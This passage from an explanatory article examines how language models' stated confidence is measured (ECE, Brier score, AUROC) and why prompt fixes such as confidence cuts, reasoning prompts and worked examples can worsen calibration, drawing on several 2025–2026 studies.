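# When prompting fixes for model miscalibration make overconfidence worse

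## What is stated confidence, and how overconfident are models now?

Stated confidence is the probability a language model gives, in writing, that its answer is correct. Anyone can ask a chatbot for it in ordinary words, and if the numbers were accurate, they would help users decide which answers to check. But the numbers are usually too high. Users and researchers often try to correct them by changing the prompt, the text that the model receives, and some of these changes make the numbers worse.

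*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample item in its prompts. The model receives the statement that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world, decides whether it is true, and gives a probability between 0 and 1 that its decision is correct. The sample reply is "False", with a confidence of 0.85. The answer is right, because Antarctica is a larger desert, but it takes many answers to judge whether 0.85 was the right confidence. Researchers call the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy calibration. A model is well calibrated at 85% confidence if it is right on about 85 of every 100 answers it gives at that level, and overconfident if it is right on only 60.

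### Scoring ten answers

Four measures recur in the research, and ten invented answers are enough to calculate all of them.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. Here the mean is 72% and the model is right six times out of ten, so the gap is 12 percentage points. A negative gap means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. The two answers at 40% were right half the time, so confidence was too low there, which offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

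Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. It sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each group regardless of sign, and averages these distances in proportion to group size:

ECE = 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.50| + 0.2 × |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.16

A lower ECE is better, but the value depends on how the answers are grouped. Merging the answers at 70% and 40% into one group lowers the ECE to 0.12 without changing any answers, so ECEs from papers that group differently are only roughly comparable. Some studies instead take the square root of the average squared distance (RMS calibration error), which is 0.164 here.

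The Brier score, which is calculated without grouping the answers, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81. The total for the ten answers is 2.52, so the Brier score is 0.252. Lower is again better. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because the expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the actual chance of being right.

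Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each pair scores one point if the right answer has higher confidence and half a point for a tie. The total here is 15 points, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625.

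A model can do well on calibration with no discrimination. For example, it could write 60%, its average accuracy, next to every answer. The table compares these reports with the original numbers and two other sets of reports on the same ten answers.

| Confidence on answers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–10 | Gap (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 40% (original) | +12 | 0.16 | 0.252 | 0.625 |
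| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 75%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| 60%, 40%, 10% | −18 | 0.18 | 0.270 | 0.625 |

Stating 60% confidence for every answer gives a perfect ECE and even a better Brier score than the original, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The third row keeps the original ranking and replaces each number with the accuracy of its group, which is the best possible result for these groups. The Brier score reflects the difference because it splits exactly into three parts. For the original numbers, these are 0.240 from the accuracy alone (0.6 × 0.4), plus 0.027 for miscalibration, minus 0.015 for separating stronger groups of answers from weaker ones.

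The last row subtracts 30 points from every original number. The model was overconfident, so lowering the numbers was the right direction, and subtracting 12 points would have helped, but subtracting 30 makes both ECE and Brier score worse. When a correction leaves calibration worse than before, the outcome is a reversal. This one is also an overshoot, because it replaced the overconfidence with a larger underconfidence.

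Something close to the constant report occurs in practice. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, reports an RMS calibration error of about 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 19.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a comparable setting. But the automatic verifier accepted only about 2% of the Claude model's proofs. Stating low confidence on every proof would produce the same small error, so the result does not show that the model can identify its rare successes.

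### Token probabilities and forecasts

Stated confidence is text the model writes about how sure it is. Token probability is the probability the model assigns, at each step, to a possible next token (a word or a piece of one). On a multiple-choice question, for example, a researcher can read off the probability of the letter "C". The two measures can differ, and stated numbers, unlike token probabilities, cluster on multiples of five. Many commercial services withhold token probabilities, so their users can get only the stated number.

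Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probability had similar ECEs for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with stated confidence slightly better in most cases. They treat the comparison with caution because once a model's written reasoning has named option C, the probability of the token "C" mostly reflects that earlier choice. The comparison also depends on language. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal.

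Confidence in an answer also differs from a forecast of a yes-or-no event, such as whether a bill will pass this year. Such forecasts are overconfident when they are too far from 50% in either direction. The overconfidence gap misses this if it is applied directly. Suppose a model gives 10% to half of a set of events and 90% to the other half, and they happen 25% and 75% of the time. The mean forecast is 50% and half of the events happen, so the gap is zero, although every forecast is 15 points too extreme. Measuring the gap on the outcome the model rates as more likely fixes this, because the model gives those outcomes 90% and they happen 75% of the time. A prompt fix that instructs the model to lower its number corrects a 90% forecast but makes a 10% forecast worse.

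A model can also forecast its own success before it starts work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its mean estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Selection probably explains part of the overconfidence, because choosing only problems rated 50% or higher favors ratings that were too high. The ratings still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714, and it solved problems rated 75% or higher about three times as often as the rest.

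### Measurements published in 2026

In the broadest recent measurement of confidence in answers, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six question sets. They registered their analysis plan in advance. They told the models to give a probability that honestly reflected how likely they were to be right, and for all but one set also asked them to reason first. Mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Weighting the paper's results for each set by the number of questions lowers these figures to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

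That average covers very different results. The following figures are means over the eleven models, calculated from the paper's results for each of them.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 84% | 59% | +25 |
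| HaluEval (judging answers supplied to the model) | 69% | 52% | +17 |

On the easy sets the models were underconfident. Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as tasks get harder and are underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does, so it doesn't fall far enough when questions get harder.

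The question sets differ in much besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a sixth, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then estimates the age at death and states its confidence that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the actual probability. Stated confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46. Some models had evidently learned the actuarial tables in training, but the gap between these increases remained when the researchers excluded responses that showed signs of this.

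Models differed widely in how closely their stated confidence tracked difficulty. On LifeEval, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability in the five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 in the other six. The same questions can also be hard for one model and easy for another. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study, was overconfident, stating 89% confidence and getting 34% right, while OpenAI's o3 was underconfident, stating 82% and getting 97% right.

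*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen somewhat newer models on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions are split equally among four categories: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of specific words in known texts, and facts that no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times. Five of the fifteen had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 expected from guessing randomly among four options with a stated confidence of 25%.

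| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so a standard warning against overconfidence would push its confidence in the wrong direction. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than several older models, and nearly all its stated confidences were either around 25% or above 80%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess, and the models tended to give that number on the unknowable questions even though they were right far more than a quarter of the time.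 ffrench-Constant and colleagues say these questions were the main source of miscalibration. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The good scores do not carry over to harder questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists. The models tested at its launch had accuracy below 10% and RMS calibration errors above 80%. By February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 34.4% of questions with a calibration error of 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 45.9% with an error of 50%. Both are among the best models on ConfidenceBench. The exam exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it only included questions that several leading models got wrong, and an outside review suggested that around 30% of the answer key for text-only chemistry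 and biology questions could be wrong.

Later models show the same spread. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 1,000 questions with images. All eight were overconfident, by amounts ranging from about 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 59.6 points for the worst model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six flagship models on financial questions that they had to answer from a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer at least 90% confidence, averaging 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5's answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right. When irrelevant documents were added, the accuracy of Fable 5's answers at that confidence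 level fell to 88.9%, while its stated confidence hardly changed. The test has only 41 questions, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording.

Grading errors of this sort inflate measured overconfidence, because a correct, high-confidence answer that the grader marks wrong counts as an overconfident mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked every apparent error by hand on 99 trivia questions. The check raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 88% to 92%, with an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937. These estimates are loose because they rest on only eight real errors, and the test was easy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used an unusual task, working out which answer a seventeen-year-old had written, and reports that for five of six frontier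 models, stated confidence either carried no information about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

### Suspected causes and attempted fixes

Part of the overconfidence seems to come from training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of good replies and usually on human preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this step. Tuning raised ECE, measured on token probabilities, by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added almost 0.03. Stated percentages also became less calibrated in all six, and the tuned models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to the same answers presented as a user's. One suspected cause is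 that the reward models that score candidate replies during training give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct. Another is that optimizing for preferred answers lowers the probability of the alternatives. The six models have at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial models is uncertain.

Users cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can add a prompt fix, which is any text added to the prompt to improve the model's stated confidence. They can add exemplars, which are worked examples that each show a question, an answer and a confidence score. They can also supply a base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen or how often answers of this kind are right. A track record summarizes how confident and how accurate the model was on earlier questions. Confidence instructions tell the model how to report its confidence,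 for instance by warning against overconfidence or prescribing a scale. Finally, users can ask the model to write out reasons, alternatives or possible flaws before it gives a number, a method that psychologists first tried on people.

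## How can the same correction help one model and harm another?

The simplest prompt fix to analyze lowers every stated confidence by the same amount. It can help a very overconfident model and harm a slightly overconfident one, and the Brier score gives the exact level of overconfidence that separates the two cases.

### Lowering every number by the same amount

Let c be the stated confidence in an answer and y the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each answer contributes (c − y)² to the Brier score. If the fix lowers confidence by d, the contribution becomes

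(c − d − y)² = (c − y)² − 2d(c − y) + d²

Now average over all the answers. The first term on the right becomes the old Brier score. The mean of c − y is the overconfidence gap, g. So

change in Brier score = d² − 2dg = d(d − 2g)

A negative change is an improvement, so the fix helps only when the cut d is between 0 and twice the gap g. The best cut is d = g, which closes the gap and improves the score by g². A cut of 2g changes the gap from g to −g and leaves the score the same. If the model is already underconfident, any cut makes the score worse. The rule ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on confidence, which matter when, for example, a 15-point cut is applied to a confidence of 10%.

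Suppose d = 0.15. One model gives 90% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time, so g = 0.20 and its score changes by 0.0225 − 0.06 = −0.0375, which is an improvement. Another gives 85% confidence on every answer and is right 80% of the time, so g = 0.05 and its score changes by 0.0225 − 0.015 = +0.0075, which is worse. The correction leaves this second model underconfident by 10 points.

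When the first model goes from 90% to 75%, its penalty rises by 0.0525 for each right answer and falls by 0.2475 for each wrong one. With 30 wrong answers in 100, the reductions outweigh the increases. The second model has only 20 wrong answers in 100, and the reductions on those are too small to offset the increases on the 80 right ones. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) similarly warns that when a method adjusts every response alike, a cut deep enough to suppress confident errors can also remove warranted confidence from correct answers.

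A uniform cut can help only by shrinking the gap, g. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, split the Brier score into parts that include the squared gap. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, starts from a shorter version, in which the score equals the variance of c − y plus g². Subtracting a constant from every c doesn't change the variance. It also doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so AUROC stays the same.

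Real prompts don't lower every confidence number equally. If the larger cuts fall on wrong answers, the fix does better than the rule predicts. If the cuts vary without any relation to the errors, it does worse by an amount equal to the variance of the cuts.

Users also can't choose d directly. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and give low confidence on almost all answers. Its mean confidence fell by 15 to 26 points, depending on the question set. GPT-3.5 had room for cuts of this size because it was very overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.418. But a uniform cut of 15 points helps only if the gap is above 7.5 points, and a cut of 26 helps only if it is above 13. The average gap in the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested was nine points, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

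Michael and colleagues' results on LifeEval, the test about ages at death, show how differently the same cut would affect real models. The last column applies the rule to the mean confidence and accuracy they report. The calculation leaves out the floor at 0, which would slightly reduce the harm.

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Change in Brier score from a 15-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
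| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | +26.8 | −0.058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | +18.5 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 | +0.007 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | +2.8 | +0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 | +0.035 |

All five models are about equally accurate here, so the difference comes almost entirely from their initial confidence. In experiments with real prompts, models that were already close to calibrated also gained the least.

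### Hard and easy questions in one model

Because of the hard-easy effect, the same correction can also help a single model on hard questions and harm it on easy ones. Suppose a model always states 85% confidence and is right on 55% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is overconfident by 10 points on average, and lowering its stated confidence by 15 points improves the Brier score by 0.0075. This is the average of a 0.0675 improvement on the hard questions and a 0.0525 decline on the easy ones, where the model's underconfidence grows from 10 points to 25.

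Whether the cut helps therefore depends on the mix of questions. If three quarters of the test were easy, the overall gap would be zero and the same cut would make the score worse by 0.0225. Someone who tunes a prompt on a hard benchmark and then uses it for routine questions may make calibration worse without noticing.

Claude Haiku 3 comes close to this invented model. On LifeEval, its overconfidence grew almost point for point with difficulty, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. A straight-line fit to its results makes it about 8 points underconfident on questions where the best possible guess has a 92% chance of being right. Cutting its confidence by 27 points would close its average gap and improve its overall score by 0.072, but on those easy questions it would leave the model about 35 points underconfident and worsen the score by about 0.12.

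### Four kinds of reversal

A uniform cut in confidence does harm only if it is too large or the model needed no cut. Real prompt fixes can also raise confidence, change the answers, or make it harder to tell strong answers from weak ones. The table compares these failures for a model that answers 100 questions. On half of them it says 95% and is right 90% of the time. On the other half it says 65% and is right 50% of the time. Each row after the first shows a different result of adding a prompt fix.

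| Result | Confidence on each half | Accuracy on each half | Gap (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 95%, 65% | 90%, 50% | +10 | 0.10 | 0.1825 | 0.74 |
| Confidence rises | 100%, 70% | 90%, 50% | +15 | 0.15 | 0.1950 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy falls, confidence holds | 95%, 65% | 80%, 40% | +20 | 0.20 | 0.2425 | 0.71 |
| Confidence overshoots | 70%, 40% | 90%, 50% | −15 | 0.15 | 0.1950 | 0.74 |
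| Average improves, discrimination falls | 70%, 70% | 90%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.50 |

Overconfidence gets worse only when confidence rises or accuracy falls. The overshoot lowered confidence too far, so it worsened calibration but not overconfidence. In this example, its ECE and Brier score are identical to those of the fix that raised confidence, so readers can't tell which of the two happened if a paper reports only these measures.

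Reporting 70% for every answer is a reversal only in a looser sense, because it brings both the gap and ECE to zero. But it worsens the Brier score, unlike the constant report in the ten-answer example. The original numbers separated strong answers from weak ones well, which lowered the Brier score by 0.04. The constant report loses that benefit and removes only 0.0125 of miscalibration.

In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt that has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before answering. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average ECE fell from 0.534 to 0.292. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, it rose from 0.159 to 0.194 while accuracy stayed at 75.3%, so the most likely reason is that the model became more confident, although ECE alone can't show whether confidence rose or fell.

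A fix can also make a model less accurate. Zhou and colleagues' full method asks each question with five prompts, from very cautious to very confident, and uses the combined confidence to pick one of the resulting answers. With this method, GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.4%, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 78.3% to 69.0%. Overconfidence didn't increase, because confidence fell further than accuracy. Choosing the most common of the five answers instead raised average accuracy to 66.8%.

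The same method probably lowers confidence too much on some question sets. It averages the five stated confidences and multiplies the result by two factors, one for how often the answers agree and one for how steady the confidences are. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the final confidence is never higher than the average. An average of 80% with both factors at 0.8 becomes 51%. Zhou and colleagues report that for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.230 to 0.099 on law questions but rose from 0.061 to 0.093 on business ethics, where there was much less overconfidence to remove.

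Losses of discrimination are easy to miss when ECE improves. When Fang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini a record of its confidence and results in an earlier quiz, its ECE improved from 0.101 to 0.080, but its AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684. The fix still helped slightly on balance, as the Brier score improved from 0.112 to 0.109. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) describes a checking step that pulls all confidence scores toward the model's actual accuracy, which lowers ECE and leaves AUROC unchanged or slightly lower. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) attributes low ECEs on medical questions about images to the same compression. On those questions, Zhou and colleagues' method discriminated less well than a method that retrains the model, with AUROCs of about 0.70 against 0.926 and 0.884, but this comparison doesn't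 show that the prompts reduced discrimination.

### Gains that come from accuracy

ECE can also improve when the model's confidence hasn't changed. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 90%. If it answers 70% of questions correctly, its ECE is 0.20 and its Brier score is 0.25. If a new prompt raises its accuracy to 85% while its stated confidence stays at 90%, its ECE drops to 0.05 and its Brier score to 0.13.

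*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas. For a model with constant confidence q and accuracy a, where q is at least a, ECE is q − a and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Both fall as accuracy rises, as long as q is above 0.5. Yates made a related point in 1982 with two imaginary diagnosticians whose Brier scores were 0.13 and 0.23. The first looked more skilled, but only 10% of that diagnostician's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's. Always forecasting those rates would have scored 0.09 and 0.2475, so the first diagnostician did worse than a constant forecast and the second did better.

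To control for accuracy, Yang, Zhang and colleagues reweight the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other model's. In the example above, each right answer after the new prompt gets a weight of 0.70/0.85 and each wrong answer 0.30/0.15. ECE returns to 0.20, so the apparent improvement disappears. They applied this and two similar controls to pairs of open-weight models, and to the same models with and without extended reasoning. For stated confidence, the controls reversed the ranking in up to 60% of comparisons in some settings.

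Their study compares models and reasoning modes, but the same arithmetic applies to one model before and after a prompt fix. The reweighting has its own bias: a model that says 85% and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting it to 70% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.15. So the control can show whether confidence changed, but it shouldn't replace the ordinary ECE as a measure of whether users can trust the model's stated confidence.

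This problem matters most for prompts that make the model reason, because reasoning changes the answers. Fang and colleagues' full method combines the record of an earlier quiz with the instruction to think step by step. On grade-school math, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 12.8% to 82.2% and lowered its ECE from 0.833 to 0.106. The gain in accuracy could account for nearly all of the drop in ECE, even if the model's confidence barely changed. The starting figures imply a mean confidence of at most about 96%. If mean confidence had stayed at 96% while accuracy rose to 82.2%, the gap between them would have been only 14 points.

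Their tests of the separate parts support this reading. The step-by-step instruction without the quiz record lowered ECE to 0.133, with accuracy at 85.1%. The quiz record without the instruction left accuracy at about 12% and lowered ECE only to 0.770. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) found the same pattern earlier in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, where the larger of eleven models from 2024 were better calibrated mostly because they were more accurate.

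A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy is useful even when it comes from better answers, but that gain won't carry over to a model that already reasons before it answers. Averaged over three question sets, the step-by-step instruction left o3-mini's accuracy at 87% and raised its ECE from 0.101 to 0.105. For gpt-oss-20B, accuracy rose by less than one point and ECE worsened from 0.159 to 0.179.

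## Do worked examples in the prompt improve confidence or supply numbers to copy?

One of the worked examples in Yang, Tsai and Yamada's prompts is a question about what a fox was looking for when it walked from the city into the forest. The answer given is "pretty flowers", chosen from five options, with 47% confidence. A model could learn from this that low scores are acceptable or that doubtful answers should get them, or it could just copy the 47%.

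### Four possible effects

At a minimum, worked examples can show a model the requested format. Models often don't follow it, and Yang, Tsai and Yamada excluded the Falcon and Mistral model families for this reason. If the examples only show the format, more replies become usable but the scores don't change.

Exemplars can also show the model the range of scores in use. A model that gives nearly every answer 90% or 95% may start writing 40% once it has seen a score that low. If it only stretches its existing scores over a wider range, their ranking hardly changes. Exemplars that pair low scores with hard questions might teach it to recognize the questions it is likely to get wrong, which should improve discrimination as well.

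The remaining possibility is that the model copies the example's score exactly or moves its own score partway toward it, which psychologists call anchoring.

The table applies these effects to the invented model from the earlier table of reversals. That model gives half its answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and the other half with 65% confidence, of which 50% are right. In the row on difficulty, the worked examples let the model separate the less accurate half into questions it gets right 80% of the time and those it gets right 20% of the time.

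| Effect of the exemplars | Stated confidence | Gap (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 95%, 65% | +10 | 0.10 | 0.1825 | 0.74 |
| Wider range | 95%, 45% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1725 | 0.74 |
| Recognizes difficulty | 95%, then 80% or 20% | +2.5 | 0.025 | 0.1263 | 0.83 |
| Moves halfway to 47% | 71%, 56% | −6.5 | 0.125 | 0.1899 | 0.74 |
| Copies 47% every time | 47%, 47% | −23 | 0.23 | 0.2629 | 0.50 |

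If the model had copied a confidence of 70% for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, because its accuracy was also 70%. But complete copying is easy to detect, because every answer gets the same number.

Partial copying is harder to detect. If a model moves a fraction w of the way from its own score c to the exemplar's score e, it reports c + w(e − c). As long as w is below 1, the answers keep the same ranking, so AUROC doesn't change. Changing only e tests for copying directly. Suppose raising the exemplar's score from 47% to 87% raises the model's mean confidence from 78% to 82%. That is a 4-point shift for a 40-point change, so w is 0.1.

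Partial copying can improve calibration. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time would give about 79% after moving a quarter of the way to an exemplar's 47%, which cuts its overconfidence from 20 points to 9. Its confidence would still not distinguish hard questions from easy ones, and the same shift would leave a model that was right 90% of the time underconfident by 11 points. So a better ECE is only weak evidence that exemplars have taught a model to judge its answers, and a better AUROC is stronger evidence.

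### Large and small models in 2024

Yang, Tsai and Yamada compared 17 prompts on eleven models and ten question sets. One prompt added the fox exemplar to a basic request for a percentage. Another added five exemplars, with scores of 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%. The researchers chose scores covering most of the range to avoid pushing the model toward any part of it.

The scores also roughly follow correctness. The 77% is attached to the correct answer that the 5 in 145,826 stands for five thousands, and the 8% to the incorrect answer that the Moon has no weather because it lacks magnetic poles. A model could in principle have learned from these exemplars that low scores go with wrong answers.

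The effect of worked examples depended on model size. They improved the scores of the seven larger models, which included Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, more than simple wording changes did, but made the scores significantly worse for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The small models improved most with a simple wording change that asked for the probability that the answer was correct instead of a confidence score.

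The best prompt for the larger models, with an average ECE of about 0.07, combined five exemplars with that wording, a fuller description of what the number should mean, and a request for the model's "best guess". With this prompt, GPT-4o's scores for right answers were clearly separated from its scores for wrong ones, which copying alone couldn't produce. But the prompt changed several things at once, so the improvement may not have come from the exemplars.

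The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, often copied confidence scores from the worked examples. When Yang, Tsai and Yamada removed every answer whose score matched one in the examples, they lost a large share of that model's answers. They then left the model out of the comparison of prompts because its confidence had almost no relation to its accuracy.

Filtering out copied scores makes sense for studying what a model does when it isn't copying, but users get those scores too. Suppose a model answers 100 questions after seeing an exemplar with 47% confidence. It copies 47% on 40 answers and gives 80% on the other 60, and 70% of the answers in each group are right. Its ECE is 0.152 over all the answers but 0.10 after the filter, so the exemplar looks better than it was.

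Copying can also make the full ECE lower than the ECE with copied answers filtered out. If the worked example shows 77%, and the model copies that on 40 answers and gives 90% on the rest, the full ECE is 0.148 and the filtered ECE is 0.20. Filtering can also change the mix of questions. If a model copies mainly on hard questions, removing the copied answers leaves an easier test.

The filter probably caught real copies, because few models would write 47% or 89% unprompted. By contrast, a 90% that matches an exemplar may just be the model's usual answer, since stated confidence clusters on round numbers, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) also found. But the filter can't catch a model that is shown 47% and writes 45% or 50%.

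The harm to the small models is more informative because it remained after the filter, so exact copying can't fully explain it. A mild pull toward the middle of the scale doesn't explain it well either. These models were overconfident and less accurate than the large ones, so somewhat lower scores should have helped them. Perhaps the pull was too strong, or the added text made their answers worse or their scores more erratic. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' confidence is also more stable when the confidence question is reworded, which fits the idea that small models respond more to incidental features of a prompt.

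Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) mention in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* that exemplars changed the pattern of scores their models gave. They decided to ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 without exemplars.

### A mixed result in 2026

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested exemplars on three newer open-weight models (Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B). The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The three exemplars for each dataset came from its training questions.

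Their Brier score compares the probability a model gives of answering a question correctly, without being shown an answer, with its accuracy over 100 attempts at that question. A model that gives a probability of 70% and gets 70 of the 100 attempts right scores 0 on that question. Its ordinary Brier score would average 0.21, because that version scores each attempt separately as either right or wrong.

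The two scores differ only by the average variance of the model's results on each question, which doesn't depend on the stated probability. Because the model answers separately, changing the prompt leaves its answers the same and changes both scores by the same amount. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the variance term is about 0.047, so its ordinary Brier score would have risen from about 0.293 to 0.319. Both are worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

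The last column below shows what each model would have scored by stating its average accuracy on every question. It is calculated from the accuracies and random-guess scores in the paper.

| Model and question set | No exemplars | Three exemplars | Average accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.192 |
| gpt-oss-20B, TriviaQA | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.158 |
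| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.041 |
| gpt-oss-20B, GSM8K | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.027 |

Worked examples made all three scores worse on trivia and slightly better on math. With them, Olmo scored worse on trivia than the 0.2745 it would have got by drawing its probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The change for gpt-oss-20B is small enough to be due to chance.

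The improvements on math are small. The models got between 93% and 96% of these problems right, so there was little miscalibration to remove. Without exemplars, Qwen3-8B scored the same as if it had reported 100% confidence every time. Reporting 97% every time would have scored 0.0425, slightly better than the model did with exemplars, so the exemplars could have produced the whole gain just by lowering its confidence slightly.

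On trivia, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.276 before the exemplars were added. If nearly all of that was overconfidence, a uniform rise in confidence of about four and a half points would explain the higher ECE with them. Less accurate ranking of the questions could also explain it. Yang, Wu and colleagues don't report the confidence scores shown in the exemplars or the models' mean confidence with them, so their results can't separate copying from the other effects.

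They asked the model to predict whether it would succeed, before it had an answer to judge, which also limits the comparison with the 2024 study. The exemplars may work differently once the model has an answer.

### Changing only the number shown

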